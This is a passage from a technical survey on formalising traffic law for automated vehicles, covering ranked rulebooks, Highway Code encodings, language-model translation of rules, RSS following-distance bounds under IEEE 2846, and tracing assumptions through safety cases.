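The Greek letters name the rules on danger, blockage and the line, and > means "ranks above". The planner compares two outcomes on the highest-ranked rule where they differ and selects the one that violates that rule less.

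This rulebook lets the car cross the line by ranking β above λ, without an explicit exception. The assumptions about "stalled" are part of β. If β counted every stationary vehicle as stalled, the car would cross the line to get past a queue at a red light.

A ranking can also be partial, which leaves the planner free to choose where the developers have no preference. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference already in a rulebook: adding a priority between unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank in a suitable way, and adding a new rule at the bottom. A company can therefore extend an international rulebook for each country. But an exception added later may not be one of these changes. If the rulebook at first contained only δ and λ, β would have to go between them, and the developers would need to recheck the earlier behaviour.

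### One van, three possible manoeuvres

Suppose a van has been stationary in the lane for thirty seconds with its bonnet open. Passing it would put the car across the line for six seconds. If the car pulls out now, it will be back in its lane one second before an oncoming vehicle arrives. No other traffic is in sight.

| | Wait behind the van | Pass at once | Let the oncoming vehicle go by, then pass |
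|---|---|---|---|
| Metric temporal logic | Complies | Violates the rule, because "clear" is false | Complies |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Complies | Forbidden by r1 | Permitted by r2 |
| Rulebook: δ, β, λ | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 6 (selected) |

Both logics rule out passing at once but allow the vehicle to pass later or keep waiting. Permission to cross does not oblige the vehicle to cross, so a very cautious planner could obey either version and wait behind the van indefinitely. The planner needs a separate goal of making progress. The rulebook includes that goal as β and selects the later pass, but it would select waiting if β and λ were swapped.

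The number of seconds matters more here than the notation. If the developers had required a one-second gap instead of a three-second gap, all three versions would allow the vehicle to pass immediately.

Censi and colleagues ran a similar test with a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. With the opposite ranking, it stayed in the lane and passed closer.

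In another test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, too close for it to stop within its braking limit. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority, it stayed in its lane, where the impact would be faster. A reader of the rulebook can see that someone ranked blame above impact speed. Censi and colleagues argue that rankings concerning safety and liability should come from public debate and regulation, not from engineers alone. Their production software had about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

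Developers can also combine these notations. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) joins ranked rules to signal temporal logic. This logic can measure how strongly a vehicle satisfies or violates a formula, as Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) explain in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*.

### Two systems for the UK Highway Code

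In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), Collenette, Dennis and Fisher present RoTRA, a program that a car can query to find out which rules apply. They analysed all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand, left out those irrelevant to automated cars, such as advice about tinted glasses, and wrote 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic.

Each rule lists a context (standard or emergency), what the car must believe about its situation, what it must intend, and the actions that follow. The car sends its beliefs and intentions to RoTRA, which returns the actions of every rule whose conditions are met. The label "must" marks an action as a legal requirement, and "should" marks it as advice. For example, if the car reports clear visibility, RoTRA instructs it that it must switch off its fog lights. One query took about a millisecond on a desktop computer.

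The solid-line exception would be awkward to add because, within one context, an extra belief can trigger more rules but cannot switch any off. Learning that a vehicle has stalled would not remove the prohibition on crossing, so developers would have to write the absence of a stalled vehicle into the prohibition itself. RoTRA also does not rank rules or check for conflicts, although Collenette and colleagues found an implicit hierarchy in the Highway Code, in which a police officer's directions override signs.

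The tests of RoTRA used simulated cars in a simple grid world and covered a traffic light, overtaking, and a right turn across traffic. A car that followed every recommendation behaved well in all three situations. Another car, called "morally bankrupt" in the paper, followed only the "must" actions. It stopped at red lights but stayed in the overtaking lane and turned right in front of oncoming traffic.

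Collenette and colleagues describe this car as, strictly speaking, driving legally, but their example of RoTRA's output lists consideration for others and driving with care among the "must" actions. The car could cut across traffic because nobody had defined these duties in a form it could apply, and "caution" would be just as ineffective without a definition.

In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) encode rules from the Highway Code's section on junctions (rules 170 to 183) in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software can translate into Prolog. One rule begins "a vehicle potentially violates entering the junction if" and then gives the conditions that the light is red and the vehicle has not stopped. A lawyer can read this without learning a logical notation.

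The system developed by Sartor and colleagues checks for exceptions after a potential violation has occurred. Simulated monitors, which work like traffic cameras, record the potential violation, and a validator checks whether the vehicle had permission. An ordinary car that enters on red commits a punishable violation, whereas an ambulance has a valid excuse. For the solid line, a monitor could record every car that crosses, and the validator could excuse those passing a stalled vehicle. The researchers demonstrated the system in a small simulation with two junctions. They assumed that all sensor readings were correct, and they did not measure error rates.

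Unlike OWL, Prolog uses the closed-world assumption, so a condition such as "it is not the case that a vehicle is approaching" is true when the sensors miss an approaching vehicle. Developers can avoid this by requiring positive evidence that the road is clear. RoTRA does this in its fog-light rule, which applies only if the car reports that visibility is clear.

### Numbers and reasons inside formulas

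Translating the law directly into formulas can bury numerical and legal decisions and lose the reasons for them. Salem and colleagues therefore record their legal analysis before they write any rules. The German rule on following distance shows the problem. A driver must generally keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks a language model's driving decisions against formal rules, uses a formula equivalent to this one:

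d = v² / 2a − v₀² / 2a₀ + v·t

Here d is the safe distance, v is the car's speed, a is its strongest braking and t is its reaction time, while v₀ and a₀ are the speed and strongest braking of the vehicle ahead. The law gives no values for a, a₀ or t. If both vehicles travel at 100 km/h and brake equally hard, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds gives a distance of about 8 metres. At the same speed, if the reaction time is one second and the car brakes at 6 m/s² and the vehicle ahead at 10 m/s², the distance is about 53 metres. The formula also omits the word "generally" and any exceptions it allows.

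Researchers can test formalized traffic rules on recorded traffic and correct them. Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated their motorway rules on data from more than 2,500 vehicles, and Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff also used recorded traffic in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll found that recordings helped them refine their definitions step by step, and that human drivers violated the formal rules to varying degrees.

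Such violations are hard to interpret because the drivers may have broken the rule or the formula may misstate it. Esterle and colleagues had not yet separated false alarms from real violations, and they wanted legal experts to check their analysis. Even if recordings show that most drivers cross a solid line after waiting five seconds behind a delivery van, they do not establish that crossing is lawful.

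Legal experts can check formulas if they take part from the start. Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues worked with a car manufacturer, a law firm and a software company on the German rules for motorway driving. They published their experience in the same workshop proceedings. They identified more than 160 relevant rules and formalised 111, using over 600 terms, many of which the lawyers had to define. They formalised 62 percent of these rules completely. The others depended on terms that the team could define only partly or not at all. About half of those terms were vague legal concepts.

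For vague terms, the team wrote two versions of a rule, one to detect definite compliance and the other to detect definite violations. In the solid-line example, a vehicle with a warning triangle behind it might count as definitely stalled, and one that moved two seconds ago as definitely not stalled. A monitor would leave the cases in between undecided, and a lawyer could review them. Using two versions shows where the rule is vague, which a single ten-second limit would hide. The team tested 26 rules in simulated scenarios of both compliance and violation, but did not report how often lawyers agreed with the results.

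Developers can also attach reasons to a formula. In a note on the ten seconds, they could cite the judgment from Hamm, state that the court gave no number, and name the person who chose this one. RoTRA does a little of this by naming its rules after those in the Highway Code, so that r226a can be traced to rule 226. Such notes would answer much of the objection, which concerns missing records more than logical notation. Salem and colleagues' rules also depended on an unexplained choice of what counts as "near". But the notes take time to write, and a formula works equally well without them, so a team under pressure can easily leave them out.

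### The congruence problem

Even a well-annotated formula can fail if the people who use it understand its words differently. Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues call this the congruence problem. They distinguish a word, the concept that somebody connects with it, and the things in the world to which the concept applies. If C₁(s) is the set of things that one person means by the word s, and C₂(s) is the set that another person means, the two interpretations are congruent when

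C₁(s) = C₂(s)

for every word they share. The machine has an interpretation in this sense too, namely the set of things that its software actually treats as s. In the solid-line example, the three could differ as follows:

| Situation | Lawyer: stalled? | Engineer's 10-second rule: stalled? | Car's software: stalled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van parked for an hour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Car waiting 15 seconds to turn left | No | Yes | Yes |
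| Broken-down trailer under a tarpaulin | Yes | Yes | No, because it does not recognise a vehicle |

The engineer's rule here leaves out the condition about waiting vehicles. A test based on this rule would pass the car turning left, because the software has the same mistake. Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues give a similar example. A machine-learning engineer trains the software only on wheeled road vehicles, while the lawyer's definition includes rail vehicles, so the car may keep too little distance from a tram.

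They propose agreeing on a small set of basic terms and defining the others from these. They acknowledge that this only moves the problem to the basic terms. Somebody still has to justify the assumption that the car's sensors can recognise a vehicle, and every requirements engineer, programmer and tester can introduce a new difference.

Their practical aim is that a legal expert would agree whenever the system judges a situation lawful. They do not expect perfect congruence, so a system may be stricter than the law but should not be more lenient. In the solid-line example, it would sometimes wait behind a vehicle that it could lawfully pass, which is legally safer but can hold up the traffic behind it.

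### Translation by language models

Formalising hundreds of rules by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, in *TR2MTL* (2024), had language models translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic step by step. According to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), GPT-4 achieved an accuracy of about 73 percent with this method. The intermediate steps contain assumptions that readers of the final formula could miss. In one example, a driver's ability to "react to traffic regulations" is interpreted as the ability to brake safely.

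Zin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 by having it translate their twenty rules about the solid line into Prolog in three ways. Human evaluators counted a translation as correct if the code ran and preserved the rule's meaning.

| Input and instructions | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| Rule rewritten in a form of Logical English, with 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Original wording, with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 (60%) |
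| Original wording, with instructions to identify roles, describe the scene, map it to logic and format the result | 15 of 20 (75%) |

The test covered only twenty rules, so a difference of three or four translations is weak evidence that the staged method is better. All three methods failed on the rule that a driver must not start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to overtake without crossing the line. None of their translations connected the narrow lane to the prohibition. In another case, GPT-4.1 replaced "or" with "and" when describing a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left.

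The translations often captured an "unless" but did not consistently state which of two conflicting rules had priority, which is like leaving out the line r2 >> r1 in defeasible logic. The model also translated vague terms into names such as safe_distance without giving a number, so a translation could be faithful to the law but unusable by a car.

The staged method makes the model list the background facts it relies on. For a rule about overtaking, one listed fact was that a solid white line separates opposing flows of traffic. That is true of the road in that rule. But other rules in the collection concern solid lines between lanes in the same direction or at the edge of the road, and drivers may cross an edge line. A reviewer can find this assumption in the list and restrict it before anyone reuses it.

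GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and current models are much stronger, so a translation made today would probably contain fewer errors than these rates suggest. A better model would not remove the need to choose a threshold, because neither the regulation nor the judgment from Hamm contains one. The model could suggest ten seconds and give a reason, but a person would still have to accept responsibility for it.

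Comparing several translations could help find such choices. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) uses nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to formalise provisions of EU law and compares the results by the decisions they encode. This suits the congruence problem because two formulas can look different and still treat every case alike. If one translation let a car pass a bus that had stood at its stop for fifteen seconds and another did not, a lawyer would have a specific question to answer. Agreement among the models would be less informative, because they could all share a misreading.

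## Assumptions about the behaviour of other road users

Before an automated car passes a stalled van, its software must calculate how large a gap in oncoming traffic it needs, which requires assuming how fast an oncoming driver might approach. Developers need similar assumptions about everyone near the car. They usually write them as bounds, the highest or lowest values they expect a quantity such as speed or braking to reach.

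### Why a vehicle cannot assume the worst

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it. A car surrounded by other cars on a busy motorway has no such action, because it cannot escape if they steer into it. Its developers could rule out this situation only by keeping the car off the road.

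City streets pose the same problem. Koopman, Osyk and Weast point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) that a vehicle would cause gridlock day and night if it expected a child to run out from behind every parked car. Human drivers judge the risk from context and slow down more when children are about than in the middle of the night.

The legal duty of care requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye argue that drivers meet this duty by making reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses such assumptions as formulas. It starts from five common-sense rules, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "be careful of areas with limited visibility".

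### Which quantities need a bound

In April 2022, IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on what developers should assume about other road users. It applies to any "safety-related model", a representation of safe driving behaviour such as RSS. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which IEEE (2022) defines as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

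The working group took a set of common scenarios and asked, for each road user, which aspects of their movement matter for safety. For example, sideways acceleration matters when a cyclist is riding beside the car, because it could bring the cyclist into the car's path. The working group's overview describes seven scenarios:

| Scenario | Examples of what developers must bound |
|---|---|
| Driving behind another road user | Their strongest braking |
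| Driving beside another road user | Their highest sideways speed and acceleration, and their longest response time |
| Driving between two road users | For the one behind: strongest acceleration, weakest braking, longest response time |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crosses the road | Their highest speed, and how quickly they can change direction |
| Oncoming traffic, for example while overtaking | Strongest acceleration, weakest braking, and how far they drift within the lane |
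| An intersection with a clear view | Strongest and weakest braking, and how quickly they can change direction |
| An intersection with a blocked view | Acceleration, braking and changes of direction of people the car cannot yet see |

Assumptions about braking need an upper bound on how hard a car in front will brake, because it might stop more abruptly than expected, and a lower bound on how hard a car behind will brake, because it might not slow down enough.

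IEEE 2846 does not set values for its assumptions. Developers must consider a maximum braking rate for the car ahead, but one company could choose 6 m/s² and another 10 m/s². The standard also sets no pass or fail criteria. This makes it usable in countries with different driving habits and for different operational design domains, but compliance is little indication of how cautious a vehicle is. On its working-group page, IEEE also excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope. IEEE's overview nevertheless presents IEEE 2846 as the only standard with a framework for acceptable risk, which seems too strong for a standard that sets no values and does not cover such errors.

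An amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds scenarios and road users. According to IEEE (2026), the approved draft went on sale in May 2026 and formal publication is planned for the summer. The project description in IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* mentions merging lanes, lane changes and guidelines for combining simple scenarios into complex ones. Like the original, the amendment does not prescribe how the automated vehicle should behave.

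### Deriving a safe following distance

RSS shows how a single bound affects driving. Suppose an automated car follows another car along a straight lane. The worst case that its developers allow for has three parts:

1. The front car brakes as hard as they assume it can. It stops after v_f² / (2·b_max).
2. The automated car needs time to respond and might still be accelerating. During that time it covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ·a.
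3. It then brakes at least as hard as its developers have promised, and stops after at most another (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min).

To avoid a collision, the initial gap must cover the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. With a = 0, this is the same formula SanDRA uses for the German rule on following distance.

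| Symbol | Meaning | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the automated car | Measured | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the car in front | Measured | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the automated car | Promise about the vehicle | 0.5 s |
| a | Its strongest acceleration during that time | Promise about the vehicle | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | The braking it will at least achieve afterwards | Promise about the vehicle | 4 m/s² |
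| b_max | The strongest braking of the car in front | Assumption about another road user | 8 m/s² |

With these values, the four terms are 10, 0.25, 55.1 and 25 metres, so the car must stay 40.4 metres behind. The distance grows to 45.4 metres with b_max = 10 m/s² and shrinks to 32.0 metres with b_max = 6 m/s².

Promises about the car's own performance can matter more than the assumption about the car in front. If the car took a full second to respond, it would need 56.5 metres. Developers can test their own car's response time, but they cannot control the brakes of the car in front.

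Suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² although the developers assumed 8. If the automated car performs only as well as they promised, it has five metres too little to stop and hits the stationary car at about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. If it brakes at 8 m/s² instead of the promised 4, it stops with more than 20 metres to spare, so a false assumption does not always cause a crash.

### What the proof covers

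Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the car responds within ρ and then brakes until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms that no collisions occur, using a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof. It also turns the model into program code in a way that preserves the proof.

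Such proofs establish only what follows from their assumptions. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge, an accident might happen if the front car brakes harder than b_max. The proof for a single lane also assumes that the front car never rolls backwards.

Koopman and colleagues found that the original proof depends on another condition. The proof compares the cars' positions once both have stopped, which is enough if the front car has the better brakes. If the rear car has much better brakes, the cars can collide before they stop, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for this case.

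They also list events that violate the model's assumptions. A boulder can fall onto the road and stop the front car faster than any brakes could. The front car can swerve aside and reveal a much slower one, or the road can suddenly ice over. None of these has its own symbol in the formula, so developers have to record them separately.

Even b_min, the braking that developers promise for the automated car itself, depends on assumptions. Worn tyres, overheated brakes or water on the brake discs can make the car brake less hard than promised.

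### The 8 as an unexplained constant

A programmer could put all these values into one line:

```
gap = max(0, 0.5*v + 0.25 + (v + 1)**2 / 8 - v_front**2 / 16)
```

The line is correct and gives 40.4 metres for two cars at 20 m/s. The 8 in it is twice the automated car's own guaranteed braking of 4 m/s². The 16 is twice the maximum braking assumed for the car in front, which is 8 m/s². An engineer who mistook the 8 for that assumption and raised it to 10 to make the car more cautious would shorten the following distance by 11 metres.

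A reviewer who worked this out still could not tell whether the 8 m/s² was a physical limit, a legal limit, a measurement or a guess. They also could not tell whether it applied only to dry roads, or whether anybody had considered motorcycles or sports cars.

According to Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, the braking values of 4 and 8 m/s² in its open-source RSS library are a rule of thumb from German driving schools, and modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². Because this source is documented, a reviewer can object that a rule for learners is weak evidence about the hardest braking on the road. At 12 m/s², the required distance in the example would be 48.7 metres.

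The library stores these values as settings, so developers can change them without editing the code. But a settings file that contains only "8" explains the number no better than the line above. A full record would give the number's source and conditions. It could also link the number to the tests and safety claims that rely on it, and to a check on the road.

### Evidence for a bound

Developers can look for bounds on other road users' behaviour in recorded traffic. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, applied the method of IEEE 2846 to almost three hours of drone recordings from the university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. For each scenario, they used the most extreme value they found as the bound. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the front vehicle never braked harder than about 2.0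 m/s².

If a developer used this value as b_max, the RSS formula would require no gap. Since the rear car would then have the better brakes, Koopman and colleagues' correction applies, but it still requires only about 1.5 metres. A car following this closely at 72 km/h would hit the car in front as soon as the front driver braked hard.

| Basis for b_max | Value | Required gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
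| Hardest braking in the Aachen recordings | 2.0 m/s² | 1.5 m |
| Driving-school rule of thumb | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| German regulation, as quoted by IEEE | 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Capability of modern cars | 12 m/s² | 48.7 m |
| No limit | Infinite | 65.4 m |

The recordings contain no emergency stops because these are rare. Even if the 328 cases were independent, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that harder braking occurs in fewer than about one in 110 cases, and a car meets that many others in a few days. The definition of "reasonably foreseeable" refers to a rate of occurrence, so a justification should include how often drivers exceed the bound, which the maximum of a small sample cannot show.

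Minimum values are even harder to find this way. Certad and colleagues obtained 0.0001 m/s² for the weakest braking of a vehicle behind, since drivers often barely touch the brakes. This value doesn't indicate how hard they would brake to avoid a collision.

Response times also depend on the situation. Earlier studies suggested that drivers take 1.5 seconds or more to brake after an unexpected hazard appears. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) analysed real rear-end conflicts and found that drivers typically start braking less than a second after the situation reaches a certain urgency, and sooner in more urgent situations. The two figures are measured from different moments, so a developer who records "1.5 seconds" should also record the moment it is measured from. Intel assumes 2 seconds for other drivers, which is cautious by either measure.

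Larger datasets would help, but they often lack brake pedal signals. *Automated Brake Onset Detection in Naturalistic Driving Data*, by Liu, Engström and Markkula, addresses this problem with a method that automatically detects when a driver starts to brake.

Regulation can also justify assumptions. IEEE's January 2022 overview found only two precedents. A German rule allowed developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, but this concerns the automated vehicle's own braking, so it only weakly supports a value of b_max. Germany's regulation on autonomous vehicles, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, refers to section 4 of the Road Traffic Regulation for the safe distance, which gives no braking value either.

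IEEE 3321, a recommended practice from April 2025, advises developers to identify suitable values for these assumptions from the context of the scenario, update them as the scenario unfolds, and validate them by examining what the safety model then does (IEEE, 2025). For example, developers could raise b_max from 8 to 10 m/s², run the model on recorded drives and see how much more often the car brakes.

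This last step is useful but carries a risk, because developers may choose whichever number makes the car drive smoothly. Intel's explanation of its sideways bounds shows how. Under RSS, two cars in neighbouring lanes can pass each other only if the assumed sideways acceleration is very low. Intel therefore chose a maximum of 0.2 m/s², since a higher value would make passing impossible in a three-metre lane. In the Aachen recordings, vehicles reached almost 1.2 m/s² while driving past each other normally. Those may have been brief peaks, whereas RSS considers acceleration throughout the response time, but the record should still state that Intel chose this number to make passing possible and did not derive it from how people drive.

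### Who decides what is reasonable

Data can show how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², but someone still has to decide what frequency is acceptable. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a similar point about RSS's distinction between assertive and aggressive driving, calling these notions "fundamentally social" because they depend on what a society accepts.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues largely agree. They expect ideas of reasonable care to change over time and want regulators to set the values. Until regulators do, developers choose them. The working group behind IEEE 2846 had members from universities and governments in 2022, but its eight voting members in May 2026 were all companies, including Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox. Regulators occasionally attend as observers. None of the voting members represents pedestrians or cyclists, who bear much of the risk if a bound is too low.

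If developers published their bounds, a cyclists' association could at least dispute an assumed maximum speed for cyclists.

### Intention and hidden people

Bounds on movement do not indicate whether a person is about to cross or is waiting for a bus. Salem and colleagues had the same problem at their pedestrian crossing.

IEEE 2846 deals with this partly by using different scenarios, but the car has to identify which one it is in. Certad and colleagues counted 4,416 cases of a car driving past a pedestrian whose path would not cross its own, and 1,464 of a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk. They could sort the cases afterwards because they had the whole recording. A car can detect only that a person is on the pavement, so if it applies the bounds for people who stay there, it is already assuming that the person will not step into the road.

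In the recordings, the highest sideways speed is 0.22 m/s for both groups, although one group was walking across the road. The figures therefore seem to be relative to each person's own direction of travel. A developer who took 0.22 m/s as the speed at which pedestrians approach the car's lane would make a dangerous mistake, so the record of a bound also needs to state what the bound is relative to.

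Developers can apply bounds to people the car cannot see, as IEEE 2846 requires at intersections with a blocked view. The speed from which the car can stop in time depends heavily on the assumed pedestrian speed. Suppose a pedestrian emerges from behind a van, two metres from the car's path, just as the car reaches the van. IEEE's overview lists a maximum walking speed of 1.8 m/s from a laboratory study. The pedestrian would then take 1.1 seconds to reach the car's path, so a car that responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² could stop in time from about 18 km/h. The overview also lists 4.6 m/s for people crossing against the rules. At that speed the pedestrian would reach the car's path before the car began to brake, so the car could not stop in time from any speed.

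The highest speed in the overview is 12.4 m/s, roughly the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. A pedestrian running out from behind a parked van at that speed is technically possible, but few people would call it reasonably foreseeable.

### The risks of caution

Choosing the most cautious values creates other problems. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that an overly defensive car confuses human drivers and blocks traffic. With Intel's starting values, which include a response time of one second and an acceleration of up to 3.5 m/s², the car in the example would have to stay 65.8 metres behind the vehicle ahead. German drivers commonly keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which would be 36 metres. In dense traffic, other drivers would probably move into the larger gap, and the automated car would have to brake to restore it, endangering anyone following closely.

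Only for b_max does each equal step towards caution add less to the gap than the one before. In the example, raising b_max from 6 to 8 m/s² adds 8.3 metres, and raising it from 8 to 12 adds another 8.3. Underestimating the front car's braking therefore changes the gap more than overestimating it by the same amount.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into small regions, such as dry level roads or icy hills, and calculating the worst case for each, so that the bounds vary with conditions. At 25 m/s, a car that can brake at 0.6 g or more needs a following distance of about 40 metres if the car ahead brakes at no more than 1 g (about 9.8 m/s²). If the automated car is on ice and the car ahead has good grip, it can need more than 700 metres. Keeping the longer distance everywhere would be safe but intolerable in good conditions.

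The car then has to recognise which region it is in, and Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty shifts to this step. The car could assume ice on a bridge when the temperature is near freezing, or expect a child when a ball rolls into the street. They suggest starting with a very cautious vehicle, perhaps limited to less than 20 km/h in many situations, and relaxing the bounds one region at a time as developers validate them. Each relaxation adds an assumption about when the new bound applies, so developers will have to record more assumptions as the car drives more naturally.

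## Tracing assumptions through development and the safety argument

When developers change an assumed limit on how other people drive, they have to find everything that relied on the old value. If they decide that the vehicle ahead might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, they have to change the following distance, the tests of that distance, and the claims that cite those tests. They can find these items reliably only if somebody has linked them.

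### From source to claim

A usable trace connects seven kinds of items. The example below follows the braking assumption through the RSS formula, using the same values as before.

| Item | Example | What the next item takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Source S3 | Rule of thumb from German driving schools | A value and the circumstances it was meant for |
| Assumption A7 | The vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | A bound with its conditions |
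| Requirement R21 | At 20 m/s, stay at least 40.4 m behind a vehicle at the same speed | A distance for each speed |
| Design element D5 | The distance controller, which reads the bound from a settings file | The behaviour to be tested |
| Test T30 | In simulation, the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the car starts 40.4 m behind it | Test conditions and a pass criterion |
| Evidence E30 | A report of 1,000 runs without a collision, using software version 4.2 | A result for that version and those conditions |
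| Claim G12 | The car does not run into a braking vehicle ahead | |

An assessor who doubts G12 can follow the links back to the driving schools, and an engineer who learns that modern cars brake harder can follow them forward to G12. The test and its report are separate items because every new software version needs a new report. If developers link the claim only to the test, nobody can see that the last run used an old version.

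An assumption can affect several items directly, so a single chain of links is not enough. T30 uses both the 8 m/s² from A7 and the 40.4 metres from R21. If the developers linked T30 only to R21 and then raised the bound to 10 m/s², they would start the simulated car 45.4 metres behind the vehicle ahead, but that vehicle would still brake at 8 m/s². The car would stop with five metres to spare, and the test would pass without checking the new assumption. A7 also needs a direct link to G12, or the claim will look unconditional.

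### Changing 8 to 10

If the team adopts 10 m/s², the figure in the German rule that IEEE quotes, engineers have to review at least the following items.

| Item | Result of the review |
|---|---|
| Source S3 | The 4 m/s² promised for the car's own braking comes from the same rule of thumb and needs better support |
| Assumption A7 | Needs a new value, source, reason and date |
| Requirement R21, following distance | Rises from 40.4 to 45.4 m at 20 m/s, and from 79.1 to 90.4 m at 30 m/s |
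| Requirement R22, detecting stationary vehicles | Stays at 135.4 m at 30 m/s, because a stationary vehicle cannot brake |
| Requirement R23, changing lanes | Fewer gaps in the next lane are long enough |
| Design element D5, distance controller | Needs a new setting |
| Design element D6, route planner | Contains its own copy of the formula, in which 16 must become 20 |
| Test T30, braking | Needs a new starting distance and harder braking ahead |
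| Test T31, cutting in | Needs more runs, because other drivers are more likely to enter a longer gap |
| Evidence E30, simulation report | Remains accurate but no longer supports G12 |
| Evidence E31, proof of the following rule | Remains valid, because the proof works for any bound |
| Claim G12, no rear-end collision | Lacks support until the new tests pass |
| Claim G15, no unreasonable disruption of traffic | Needs another look because of the longer gaps |
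| Field indicator for hard braking ahead | Needs a new threshold |

R22 and E31 stay as they are, but somebody has to confirm that they can. The planner's copy of the formula is the easiest item to miss. Searching the code for 8 would find only the value for the car's own braking, and a tool that follows links would find the formula only if somebody had linked it to A7.

### Keeping the links in an engineering model

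Teams can keep such links in a spreadsheet, but they have to update it by hand whenever a requirement or test changes. In model-based systems engineering, developers describe requirements, architecture and tests as connected elements of a formal or semi-formal model, often in SysML. The links are part of the model, so a tool can follow them.

*Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (Nolte and Maurer, 2025) compares how three standards treat traceability. ISO 26262 requires traceability between safety requirements and the hardware and software architecture. ISO 21448 calls traceability "desirable" but sets no specific requirements. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the general systems engineering standard, requires traceability documentation for every process it defines.

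The car standards also require little at the beginning of the chain. ISO 26262 requires developers to state assumptions about the vehicle's behaviour in the item definition, the document that starts development, but Nolte and Maurer found that the standard covers stakeholders' needs mainly where laws and standards express them. They also found that ISO 21448 does not mention these needs explicitly. Yet ISO 21448 requires criteria for acceptable risk, which developers can hardly set without asking who bears that risk.

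Nolte and Maurer propose to record expert knowledge in an ontology, derive a specialised version of SysML from it, and build the models in that language. In their example, a car passes a row of parked vehicles as a hidden pedestrian steps out between two of them. The model contains a pedestrian where ordinary SysML would have a generic "block", and it links the person in the use case to the general public as a stakeholder. A traffic expert can therefore read more of the diagram, and an engineer can trace its terms back to the ontology.

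The example shows that such models are possible, but Nolte and Maurer did not measure whether they save time or prevent errors. They describe drawing the diagrams by hand as tedious, particularly for people with little modelling experience, and warn that people who know both driving and modelling are hard to find. They add that a model can help keep recorded items consistent but cannot ensure they are complete.

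Software can check some of the links. *Checkable Safety Cases* (Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues) connects particular types of claim to engineering models. For instance, a claim that developers have reduced the risk of a hazard must refer to an entry in the hazard list. The tool reports a broken link if somebody deletes that entry, and it warns if somebody adds a hazard that no claim in the safety case covers. Other proposed checks look for outdated evidence and for changes to the ODD that might invalidate an assumption.

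In the braking example, such checks could flag E30 as soon as the controller changed. The checks work only for claims that developers have written in the specialised form. An engineer has to read the other claims, which remain free text. Cârlan and colleagues illustrated the method with a system that steers a car through intersections and then hands control back to the driver. They describe maintaining safety documents by hand as slow, but give no figures for how much work the tool would save.

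### Assumptions between companies

Many links cross from one company to another. A brake supplier may develop one product for many customers without knowing which vehicles will use it. ISO 26262 calls such a product a safety element out of context. The supplier bases its development on assumptions about the safety requirements a vehicle will place on the product and the design around it. The integrator, the company that builds the product into a vehicle, has to check whether those assumptions hold for that vehicle. If one does not, either the vehicle or the product has to change.

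Engineers can express this arrangement more exactly as an assume-guarantee contract, written (A, G). A is what the component requires of its surroundings, and G is what it delivers if A holds. If K describes the vehicle and its operating conditions, the integrator has to show that

K ⇒ A

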